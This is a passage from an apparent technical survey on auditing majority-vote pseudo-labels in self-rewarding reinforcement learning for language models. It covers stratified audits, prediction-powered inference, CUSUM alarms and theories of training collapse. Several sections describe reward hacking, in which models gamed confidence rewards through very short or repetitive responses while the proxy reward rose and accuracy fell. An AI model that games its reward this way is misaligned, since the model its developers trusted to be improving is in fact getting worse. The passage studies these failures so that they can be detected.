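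The majority share is available for every question without any labels, and pseudo-labels with a high majority share are often more accurate. Researchers can use this to choose a better sample. They divide the questions into groups, called strata, by majority share, then sample each stratum separately. If stratum $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all the questions and $\hat p_h$ of its sampled labels are right, the estimate and its variance are

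$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\hat p_h,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The table shows an invented training set with an overall label accuracy of 80% and two ways to distribute 154 audits.

| Majority share | Share of questions | Label accuracy | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 50% | 96% | 77 | 48 |
| 40% to 75% | 30% | 80% | 46 | 58 |
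| Below 40% | 20% | 40% | 31 | 48 |

A simple random sample of 154 questions would have a margin of 6.3 points. Sampling in proportion to the size of each stratum reduces it to 5.4. The Neyman sample (Neyman, 1934) reduces it to 5.0 by making $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. This puts more of the audits in strata where right and wrong labels are more evenly mixed.

The Neyman sample over-represents uncertain questions, so its raw accuracy is misleading. Suppose 46 of the 48 labels are right in the top stratum, 46 of 58 in the middle and 19 of 48 at the bottom, for a total of 111 of 154, or 72%. Weighting each stratum by its share of the training set gives $0.5\times0.958+0.3\times0.793+0.2\times0.396$, or 80%. When each question has its own chance of selection, the equivalent rule weights it by the inverse of that chance, as Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952. The weights depend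 only on how the researchers chose the questions, so for a fixed audit set they stay the same even if the majority shares change later.

The proportional sample is usually the safer of the two. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs using human judgements and automatic scores of the same model responses. On three preference datasets, sampling without score strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling from ten strata. The effect of unequal allocation based on the scores varied widely across 19 question-answering systems, from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the allocation rule cut the top stratum's sample from 25 labels to 5 because its automatic scores were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of its answers.

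Majority share can fail in the same way, because a model that settles on a wrong answer has a majority share of 100%. If label accuracy in the top stratum of the example fell from 96% to 70%, the proportional sample would have a margin of 7.1 points and the Neyman sample 7.7. The Neyman sample would therefore be less precise when the audit mattered most. Using too many strata can also increase the error. In one case with 100 labels and 40 strata, 30 strata received only two labels each, and Liu and colleagues found that halving the number of strata per group reduced the error. None of their data came from self-rewarding training, so the size of the benefit from stratifying by majority share is unknown.

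### Combining automatic verdicts with trusted ones

The previous section used expert verdicts on a small sample to adjust a model auditor's acceptance rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this adjustment into a general method, usually shortened to PPI, and trace its formula for an average to the difference estimator of survey sampling. Let $f$ be the auditor's verdict and $y$ the expert's, each 0 or 1. With $N$ automatic verdicts and a separate random sample of $n$ responses that have both, the estimate is

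$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),$$

with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}.$$

The estimate averages the automatic verdicts and uses the expert sample to correct their bias. The interval is valid even if the auditor is inaccurate, as long as the expert sample is random and the auditor has not learned from it.

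Whether PPI saves labels depends on the accuracy being measured. If $N$ is very large, PPI gives a more precise estimate than the expert labels alone only when $\operatorname{Var}(f-y)$ is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(y)$. At an accuracy of 80%, this means the auditor must disagree with the experts on less than about 16% of responses. At 95%, the limit is about 5%. An auditor that reduces the number of expert labels needed at the start of a run can therefore increase it once the model has improved.

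Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by multiplying the automatic verdicts' contribution by a weight,

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the auditor's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. With the best weight, $n$ expert labels give the same precision as $n/\big(1-\operatorname{corr}(y,f)^2/(1+n/N)\big)$ expert labels used alone, which is never less than $n$. The table, calculated from these formulas, gives this number for 100 expert labels combined with 2,000 automatic verdicts. The weaker auditor has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the stronger one has 0.97 and 0.9.

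| Auditor | True accuracy | Worth with PPI | Worth with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 108 labels | 147 labels |
| Weaker | 95% | 43 labels | 117 labels |
| Stronger | 80% | 307 labels | 345 labels |
| Stronger | 95% | 131 labels | 201 labels |

The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than expert labels alone applies to large samples. With few labels, the estimated weight is noisy. The correction also helps less if the auditor's scores have already been used to stratify the sample. Liu and colleagues found that corrections of this kind reduced the error on preference data by 4% to 38% when the sample was not stratified by score. Once they had sampled from ten strata, even the best possible linear correction with fixed weights removed only another 1% to 5%, and one version with weights fitted from the labels made the error 3% to 9% larger. Stratified sampling is simpler, so it is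 the better choice when researchers can score the responses before choosing which ones experts will judge.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human and automatic ratings a study needs for a given statistical power, and recommends more human ratings for the kinds of response on which the judge is hard to trust. If a team has no suitable auditor and must train one on the audit labels, it should not test the auditor on those same labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023) addressed this case in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and found their method more powerful than reserving some of the labels only for training.

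PPI has little use in mathematics when answer keys exist, because a program can then check every question in the audit. It is better suited to self-rewarding training on open-ended tasks, but the experiments in these papers used other kinds of data.

### Repeated audits and false alarms

A 95% interval is designed for one look at the data. If the true accuracy never changes and an engineer tests fresh samples against the known starting level at 100 checkpoints, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. With 20 checkpoints it is 64%. If the tests share questions, their results are correlated and this chance grows more slowly, but it still rises far above 5%.

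If the number of audits is fixed in advance, the simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level equally among them. Each of ten comparisons then uses a 0.5% level, and the multiplier in the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.81. *evalci* uses Holm's more powerful 1979 procedure, which ranks all the comparisons together and so suits an analysis after the run better than an alarm during it.

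Confidence sequences suit engineers who want to check continually. Darling and Robbins introduced them in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of being right at one chosen sample size, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of being right at every sample size simultaneously. Engineers can therefore look as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula that, for verdicts of 0 or 1, has a margin of

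$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

after $t$ labels, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. After 1,000 labels, this is 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary interval at 80% accuracy. Tighter versions, which need numerical calculation, can stay within twice the ordinary width.

Self-rewarding training complicates the use of confidence sequences in two ways. First, each audit needs new labels, because auditing the same 200 questions ten times does not produce 2,000 independent labels. Second, the model changes during training, so the sequence estimates the average accuracy over all the audits so far. If accuracy was 80% for the first 500 steps and has been 60% since, the running average at step 600 is still 77%.

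Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, using image classifiers that updated themselves on unlabelled images. This resembles self-rewarding training but involves neither language models nor reinforcement learning. Their alarm rule, adapted from Podkopaev and Ramdas, goes off when the lower limit for the running error rate exceeds the upper limit for the original error rate plus a tolerance, usually 5 points. They capped the chance of any false alarm at 20%. They mainly tested a version that uses the classifier's uncertainty instead of labels, with the labelled version as the standard for comparison. When they set the learning rate too high, the classifier started putting every image in one class, and the alarm went off soon after. They caution that the alarm may still come too late where delays have serious consequences,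 and suggest change-detection methods as an alternative.

The classic method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, the engineer keeps a running total that starts at 0. Each wrong pseudo-label adds $\ln(0.4/0.2)=0.69$ and each right one subtracts $\ln(0.8/0.6)=0.29$. The engineer resets the total to 0 whenever it becomes negative, so that a long accurate period does not hide a recent fall. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

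While accuracy stays at 80%, the total tends to fall. A result that Gary Lorden published in 1971 implies that the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least $e^h$, which is nearly 100,000 when $h=11.5$. After accuracy drops to 60%, the total rises by an average of about 0.105 per label and reaches the threshold after roughly 110 labels. The method is much less sensitive to drops smaller than the one it targets. At 75% accuracy, the total still tends to fall, so an alarm could take a very long time.

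### An audit schedule for a 1,000-step run

The schedule below uses a fixed audit set to detect moderate and gradual falls in label accuracy, and a CUSUM on the training batches to detect sudden ones. It assumes a run on mathematics questions whose answers are known but withheld from training, a starting label accuracy of about 80%, and 32 new questions per step with 64 rollouts each.

Before training, the researchers choose 300 training questions at random, in proportion to the size of each majority-share stratum. They sample 64 rollouts for each question with the run's own settings and take the vote. They then repeat this with the unchanged model to see how many labels flip by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar comparison of two samples from one model as a null test. The researchers audit the same 300 questions every 100 steps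 and compare each result with the one from step 0.

To keep the chance of any false alarm across these ten comparisons to about 5%, they report a change only if it exceeds 2.81 standard errors. Suppose 42 labels have gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 9 points with a standard error of 2.5, so they report the change. If 5% of labels go from wrong to right, as in this example, 9 points is also the smallest fall that one audit would detect with 80% power. If 10% do, the smallest detectable fall is almost 12 points, which is why the null test is worth running.

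Between audits, a script uses the logged rollouts to check five randomly chosen questions from each training batch against their known answers, then updates the CUSUM, which has a threshold of 11.5. The chance of a false alarm over the run's 5,000 labels is about 5%.

| Part | When | Reference answers | Extra rollouts | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit set | Twice at step 0, then every 100 steps | 300 | 230,400 | A fall of 9 points from the start |
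| CUSUM on batches | Every step | 5,000 | None | A sudden fall from 80% to 60%, after about 22 steps |

The extra rollouts add about 11% to the 2.05 million that training generates. If the answers come from a published dataset, labeling takes almost no time. If experts have to work out the answers at ten minutes each, labeling takes 50 hours for the fixed set and another 833 for the CUSUM. Most teams would then run only the fixed set and accept that they might discover a collapse up to 100 steps late.

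Accuracy sometimes rises before it falls, and a comparison with step 0 can miss the fall. The researchers can instead compare every pair of checkpoints. This takes 55 comparisons and raises the multiplier to 3.32, but the smallest detectable fall increases only from 9 points to between 10 and 11. The CUSUM's starting level is also an estimate. If the true level is 76% instead of 80%, false alarms become more frequent, so it is safer to set the level near the lower end of the first audit's interval. The false-alarm calculation also holds only if each question is new, so it fails when a run repeats a small training set many times, because the same wrong labels return on every pass.

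Open-ended tasks need new verdicts at every checkpoint. For the fixed set, that would take 3,300 expert verdicts, or 550 hours. Using PPI++ with the stronger auditor, a team could instead collect 100 expert verdicts and 2,000 automatic ones at each of the 11 checkpoints. This would take 183 hours of expert time and detect a fall of about 12 points from 80%.

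## Reading changes in accuracy during training

Reward accuracy can fall during training for three reasons. Correct pseudo-labels may have become wrong, votes may have concentrated on answers that were already wrong, or the share of correct rollouts may have changed on questions with wrong labels. Only the first also lowers label accuracy, and the third can lower reward accuracy while the model is improving.

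### Separating the causes of a fall

All three reasons follow from the identity relating label accuracy to reward accuracy, because rewards are wrong only on wrongly labelled questions, where the share of wrong rewards is $m+c$, the majority share plus the correct share. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for its "reward noise rate", which equals one minus reward accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1.

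Suppose label accuracy stays at 60% throughout a run. At first the model's wrong answers vary widely, and $m+c$ averages 0.30 on the wrongly labelled questions. Reward accuracy is then $0.6+0.4\times0.70=0.88$. Later the model gives nearly the same wrong answer every time, $m+c$ reaches 0.95, and reward accuracy is $0.6+0.4\times0.05=0.62$. Reward accuracy has fallen by 26 points, with no change in label accuracy, because the lucky hits have almost disappeared.

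While label accuracy stays at 60%, reward accuracy cannot fall below 60%. So if reward accuracy drops below the label accuracy measured in an earlier audit of the same questions, some correct labels must have since become wrong.

Reward accuracy on a question drops suddenly when its pseudo-label changes from correct to wrong. If the model divides its rollouts between the correct answer and one wrong answer, accuracy drops from 1 to 0. If each answer has only 20% of the rollouts and the rest are spread over other answers, it drops from 1 to about 0.6.

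Reward accuracy can be a misleading guide to changes in the correct share. Take a wrongly labelled question where the majority answer has share $m=0.4$ and the correct answer has share $c=0.1$, so reward accuracy is 0.5. If the correct share grows to 0.35 at the expense of scattered answers, reward accuracy falls to 0.25, even though the model has become better at the question. If the correct answer then overtakes the wrong one, reward accuracy jumps to 1. If the correct share instead shrinks from 0.1 to zero, reward accuracy stays at 0.5 when the lost rollouts move to the majority answer and rises to 0.6 when they scatter. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the method of Lin and colleagues as a response to this disappearance of correct answers, since it intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched.

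If researchers audit the same $M$ questions twice, they can divide a fall exactly among its causes. With primes for the later audit, the increase in the share of wrong rewards is

$$\frac1M\left[\sum_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}(m_i'+c_i')-\sum_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}(m_i+c_i)+\sum_{\text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}}\big((m_i'-m_i)+(c_i'-c_i)\big)\right].$$

The table applies this to an invented audit of 100 questions, in which label accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and reward accuracy from 88% to 67.7%.

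| Change between the audits | Questions | Effect on the share of wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Label turned wrong, with $m+c$ now averaging 0.80 | 13 | +10.4 points |
| Label turned right, with $m+c$ previously averaging 0.40 | 3 | −1.2 points |
| Label still wrong, majority share up by 0.35 | 37 | +13.0 points |
| Same 37 questions, correct share down by 0.05 | 37 | −1.9 points |
| Label still right | 47 | 0 |

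Just over half of the 20.3-point fall in reward accuracy comes from questions whose labels were wrong all along. An engineer who saw only the reward-accuracy curve might assume that the labels of twice as many questions had turned wrong as actually did.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on whether they are undeserved 1s or undeserved 0s, whose shares on a wrongly labelled question are $m$ and $c$ respectively. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with artificial reward errors. With the total error held constant, final performance was lower when more of the errors were undeserved 1s. When the model rewarded itself on the same problems, errors accumulated and a growing share of them were undeserved 1s. A fall in the correct share can therefore make the errors more harmful without changing reward accuracy.

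Tan and colleagues measure this shift by taking the ratio of undeserved 0s to undeserved 1s and subtracting $c/(1-c)$, the ratio that random flips would give. Negative values are supposed to indicate too many undeserved 1s. But for a majority vote on one wrongly labelled question, the first ratio is $c/m$, which is never below $c/(1-c)$, so the measure cannot be negative. The negative values they report for majority voting presumably come from pooling questions. Plotting $m$ and $c$ separately avoids this problem.

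### The sharpening theorem

He et al. give a mathematical explanation of why votes gather on one answer. The formula in the first section describes full optimisation against one fixed vote. Repeating it with $\beta=1$ raises the majority answer from 50% to 95% in three rounds.

Their theorem describes what happens when every round takes a new vote and goes only part of the way. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the probability of all other answers after round $k$, $\eta_k$ the fraction of the distance to the optimum that the update covers, and $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$. Then

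$$\epsilon_{k+1}=\epsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)(1-\epsilon_k)}{\alpha-(\alpha-1)\epsilon_k}\right).$$

The factor in brackets is always below 1, so the other answers lose probability in every round and eventually vanish. The model ends up with its original distribution restricted to responses that reach the majority answer, so different ways of reaching that answer keep their relative probabilities.

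The theorem assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round and that every update increases that answer's probability. The second assumption is too weak as stated, because the probability could converge to a value below 1 if the increases keep shrinking. The proof uses a stronger condition, that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer never changed in 50 steps, and its share rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. However, their ordinary runs use 8 rollouts, and an answer with a probability of 6.6% is missing from 58% of groups of 8. Stability with 1,024 rollouts is therefore weak evidence of stability in an ordinary run.

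If the majority answer to every question stayed the same during training, label accuracy would be constant. On wrongly labelled questions, $m$ would approach 1 and $c$ would approach 0, so reward accuracy would fall until it equalled label accuracy. In the example above, it would fall from 0.88 to 0.60. Meanwhile, the model's average score on the training questions would approach 60%, which is an improvement for many models. Sharpening can therefore explain an early gain in score together with a fall in reward accuracy.

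It cannot explain labels that change from right to wrong, because the first assumption rules out such changes. But in the runs where He and colleagues saw reward accuracy fall below 1%, nearly all the labels that were right at the start must have turned wrong.

Sampling error can change whether a label is correct. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 55% and a wrong one 45%. With 8 rollouts and random tie-breaking, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 39% of the time. Training on each win makes the wrong answer more likely, and a few wins in a row can make it the model's preferred answer, which later votes then reinforce. Something similar happened when He and colleagues trained separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with a confidence reward. On one problem, the response with the highest reward alternated between right and wrong, and over 100 epochs the model's own answer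 went from right to wrong. Two other problems went from wrong to right, and the other 22 did not change. Because sampling error can change labels in either direction, it is a poor explanation for the loss of almost every correct label.

### Runs that improve and then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on the roughly 17,000 mathematics questions of DAPO-17k. Each step used 64 questions, with 8 rollouts per question. They evaluated the model on three sets of competition questions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 responses per question.

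At first, training on majority votes did as well as or better than training on true answers on all three benchmarks. Reward accuracy and test scores then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The model's entropy, a measure of how much its next-token choices vary, also fell faster than it did when training on true answers.

The settings changed when the collapse came:

- **Updates per batch.** Applying one update to all 64 questions was the most stable choice. Splitting them into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, because most of the updates used rewards computed from an older version of the model. Those 20 steps contain 1,280 updates, so part of the apparent speed comes from counting in steps.
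- **Rollouts per question.** Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data. More rollouts make a vote more reliable at the start, but here they shortened the run.
- **Temperature.** At 0.6 and 0.8 label accuracy became unstable early. At 1.2 training remained stable for longer but reached a lower peak than at 1.0.
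- **Penalty for leaving the original model.** A weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made the results more variable.

Even with the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. The theorem could not have been used to predict this timing, because the default runs had no penalty and therefore no setting that corresponds to the theorem's $\beta$.

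Shafayat and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a different algorithm, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. When they trained on MATH or on AIME questions from 1983 to 2023, the best scores on other tests were about the same as those from training on true answers. On DAPO, the score rose just as fast at first, peaked between 400 and 600 steps at about 75% of the final score with true answers, and then fell. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

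On DAPO, test accuracy fell at the same time as the proxy reward and the model's divergence from its starting point suddenly jumped. Afterwards, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

With 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO's 17,398 questions takes 1,087 steps, so the score peaked when the model had trained on between 37% and 55% of them. If the run went through the set in order, the model had trained on each of these questions only once, so repeated sharpening of individual questions cannot have caused the decline. In He and colleagues' experiments, a base Llama model collapsed by step 40, after training on at most 2,560 of the 17,000 questions. In both cases, updates on some questions must have damaged the model's answers to others.

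During the first pass through the data, every label in a training batch is for a question that the model has not yet trained on. If label accuracy falls between batches of similar difficulty, earlier training has therefore made votes on new questions worse. From the second pass onwards, accuracy on training batches also depends on the effect of having trained on the same questions before.

### Five rewards and their failures

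Confidence-based rewards have no pseudo-label, so the decomposition above does not apply to them. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting on the same model and data, tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | Failure | Signs in the training log |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline | Slow loss of label accuracy and test score |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline | Slow loss of label accuracy and test score |
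| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses | Falling length and entropy |
| Token-level entropy | Repetition | Falling entropy, repeated text |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition | Falling entropy, repeated text |

Majority voting and self-certainty did not collapse within one pass. The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response gets a reward of 0.36 and a 100-token response gets 0.006, whether or not they are correct.

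Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but gives a new one to responses padded with predictable tokens. Under the token-level entropy reward, a response of 50 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 scores −0.5. Adding 150 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.02 improves the score to −0.14. He and colleagues suggest that average log-probability would probably correct the length bias of the probability reward. But it is already one of their five rewards, called "trajectory-level entropy", and training with it failed because the model repeated itself.

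The self-certainty reward was unusually insensitive to the number of rollouts and updates per batch, but the model also improved less. For the other confidence rewards, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse, and the scores correlated better with correctness. For these methods, that correlation is better to track during training than the accuracy of the single most confident response. Checking response length and repetition takes almost no effort and can identify two of the failures without reference labels.

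### Training-set size and model family

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Runs on 32 or 128 questions remained stable, and runs on 512 or more collapsed. The boundary for this model and these settings therefore lies between 128 and 512 questions, and three random seeds gave consistent results at the sizes on either side of it.

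Every run had the same number of steps, so the stable runs repeated their questions most often. A run on 32 questions went through them 600 times, a run on 128 questions 150 times, and a run on 16,384 questions little more than once. On 32 questions, the majority share approached 100% while the true reward stayed high, so votes can converge on one answer without the run collapsing.

He et al. think that a model learning a few questions makes local changes that leave the rest of its behaviour intact. Their evidence is that divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 for the run on 32 questions and about twice that for the run on 512. This is weak support, because Shafayat et al. saw divergence jump at collapse, so the larger divergence could be a result of the collapse and not its cause.

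A separate comparison of four complete datasets, ranging from 8,000 to 56,000 questions, also showed more reward hacking on the larger ones. Each run made one pass through its dataset at 64 questions per step, so training lasted about 125 steps on the smallest dataset and 875 on the largest. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of training length.

Collapse also depends on the model. Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout training for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning examples, but fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Fine-tuning delayed collapse in the Llama models but never prevented it. In both families, the base models started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner than the fine-tuned ones.

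He et al. conclude that Qwen models are more stable than Llama models. However, their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the Qwen models had 1.5 billion parameters, the Llama models had 8 billion, and the two were fine-tuned on different data. Size also matters, since the smaller model in each family remained stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. A result from one small model is therefore a poor guide to how long a larger one will remain stable.

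### Masking the wrong labels

In the runs so far, accuracy and performance fell together. Wang and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the fall in performance. On DAPO-17k, they trained the three Qwen3 models from their label-correction experiments in three ways: with true answers, with majority-vote pseudo-labels, and with majority-vote pseudo-labels after masking every question whose pseudo-label was wrong.

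Performance improved and then rapidly deteriorated when training used all the pseudo-labels, but it remained stable on all three models when the wrong ones were masked. Label accuracy had also been falling steadily before performance dropped sharply, which fits a causal explanation. The fall in label accuracy was an early warning for these models, although Wang and colleagues don't say how many steps ahead it came.

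The experiment is good evidence that the runs would not have collapsed without wrong labels. Majority voting on the remaining questions still sharpened the model's answers but did no comparable harm. Right labels give the same rewards as true answers, so the masked run was in effect ordinary training with true rewards on the questions the model could already answer by majority vote.

But masking does not show which wrong labels caused the collapse. It removed both labels that were wrong from the start and labels that turned wrong later, and it stopped each newly wrong label from influencing the next update. A run that masked only the questions with wrong labels at step 0 would help separate these effects. If that run still collapsed, labels turning wrong during training would be enough to cause the collapse.

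### Coupling between questions

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for why labels turn wrong and why this happens only with many questions. All the questions share the model's parameters, and some parameters move every answer in the same direction, for example through a preference for a particular number. Every question trains this shared preference, whereas each question's own tendency is trained only when that question comes up.

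Ding's simplest model has $N$ questions with two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on question $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question, $v$ is shared, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. The probability of answering + is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With three rollouts per vote, the average push that a question receives from its own majority vote is

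$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push always favours the answer to which the model already assigns the higher probability. It is weak when $p$ is near 0.5, strongest when $p$ is 0.21 or 0.79, and weak again when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half lean equally towards −, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. Then a chance run of votes moves $v$ slightly towards +. If the model is still undecided, the questions that lean towards + push harder and those that lean towards − push less, so $v$ moves further towards +. If the model is already confident, with probabilities above 0.79 or below 0.21, the effect reverses and the shift dies out.

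The outcome depends on a race. Over time, with learning rate $\eta$, each preference changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term makes the model more confident in its separate answers, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second moves all the answers together and does not shrink. With more questions, the model therefore remains undecided for longer and the shared shift has more time to grow. If the shift becomes large enough, questions that leaned towards − change to +, including those for which − was correct.

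The number of questions at which this starts to happen is approximately

$$N_c\approx\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

Here $a$ is the initial strength of preference and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the largest push. $\Lambda_c$ depends logarithmically on the size of the chance shift that starts the process, and was about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$ and initial probabilities of 62% for the preferred answers, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulations gave 536. In runs above the threshold, 80% of the majority answers were right at the start. By the end, the average reward was 0.999 but 50% of the answers were right, because the model gave the same answer to every question.

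This resembles the boundary that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 questions, but the numerical agreement is not evidence, because Ding chose $\lambda=0.1$ for the simulation and did not measure it in a language model. The qualitative agreement is more informative. Less confident models collapse at smaller $N$ in the theory, and base models with higher entropy collapsed sooner in practice. The theory also fits the decline on DAPO before any question had repeated.

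Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it trained on its own majority votes. It collapsed more often when there were more questions or the sampling temperature was higher.

A second version ran the network on the digits twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run collapsed. For this network, that is direct evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse.

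Predicting collapse in advance worked less well. Predictions from measurements of the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, though they ranked runs by risk well. They mostly underestimated the risk. The theory predicted almost no risk for one confident network, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because training changes how strongly questions affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

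The theory suggests that an audit can help show why labels turn wrong. Sampling error should produce different plausible mistakes, while a shared preference should make the same answer start to become the label on unrelated questions. The Qwen model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* fits the second description, since it answered 0 to a question about sucrose and to another about a wheel.

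However, answers can be coupled even when they vary. When Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across questions, the small network stopped giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because its answers began to follow another shared pattern unrelated to the task.

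## Using signals that need no labels

You can compute the majority share, the entropy of the answers, and the flip rate from any training log without reference labels. The flip rate is how often a question's pseudo-label changes from one vote to the next. All three change as votes settle and are good measures of how stable a pseudo-label is. Whether a stable pseudo-label is also correct varies with the model and the questions, and checking this still requires an audit with reference labels.

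### Why agreement cannot reveal a wrong majority

The first section distinguished a wrong most probable answer from sampling error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes this split exact for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is correct, and let $N$, an odd number, be the number of rollouts. Let $B=1$ if the more probable answer is wrong and $B=0$ if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that the vote elects the less probable answer. The chance that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

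$$U=(1-B)V+B(1-V),\qquad\text{with}\qquad V\le e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}.$$

$V$ shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If the more probable answer is right, $U$ equals $V$, so the error approaches zero. If it is wrong, $U$ equals $1-V$, so the label becomes almost certain to be wrong, because only sampling error could produce a correct one.

If each rollout on a question is correct with probability 0.4, the majority is right about 32% of the time with 5 rollouts and about 5% with 65. The bound is loose here, since it would take 150 rollouts to guarantee the 5%, but it correctly predicts that accuracy falls as rollouts are added. Meanwhile, the label becomes steadier. Two successive votes from the same model disagree about 43% of the time with 5 rollouts and about 10% with 65.

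If there are more than two possible answers and the favourite is wrong, a vote that does not pick the favourite may still pick another wrong answer, so the chance of a correct label is at most $V$.

A training set mixes easy and hard questions, and its label accuracy can rise and then fall as each vote uses more rollouts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that observed this pattern and attributed it to the mixture. Suppose rollouts are correct with probability 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Label accuracy is 67% with one rollout, 71% with 5 and 62% with 65, and it approaches 60% as the number of rollouts grows. Between 5 and 65 rollouts, the share of labels that would change on a second vote drops from 20% to 4%. An engineer who judged the labels by their stability would therefore choose 65 rollouts over 5, even though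 the labels would be less accurate.

Without labels, no statistic computed from a single question's rollouts can show whether the majority answer is correct. Suppose the probability of a correct rollout is 0.4 on one two-answer question and 0.6 on another. The logs for the two questions look the same once the names of the answers are swapped. Majority share, entropy and flip rate ignore the names, so they behave identically in both cases. Any further information has to come from a regularity across questions, such as a tendency for unanimous answers to be right, and whether that regularity holds is an empirical question about the particular model and set of questions.

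Majority share can rise without any matching rise in label accuracy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports this for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025. The majority share rose towards 100% while label accuracy stayed close to zero, and the test score ended at zero.

### What majority share and entropy predict

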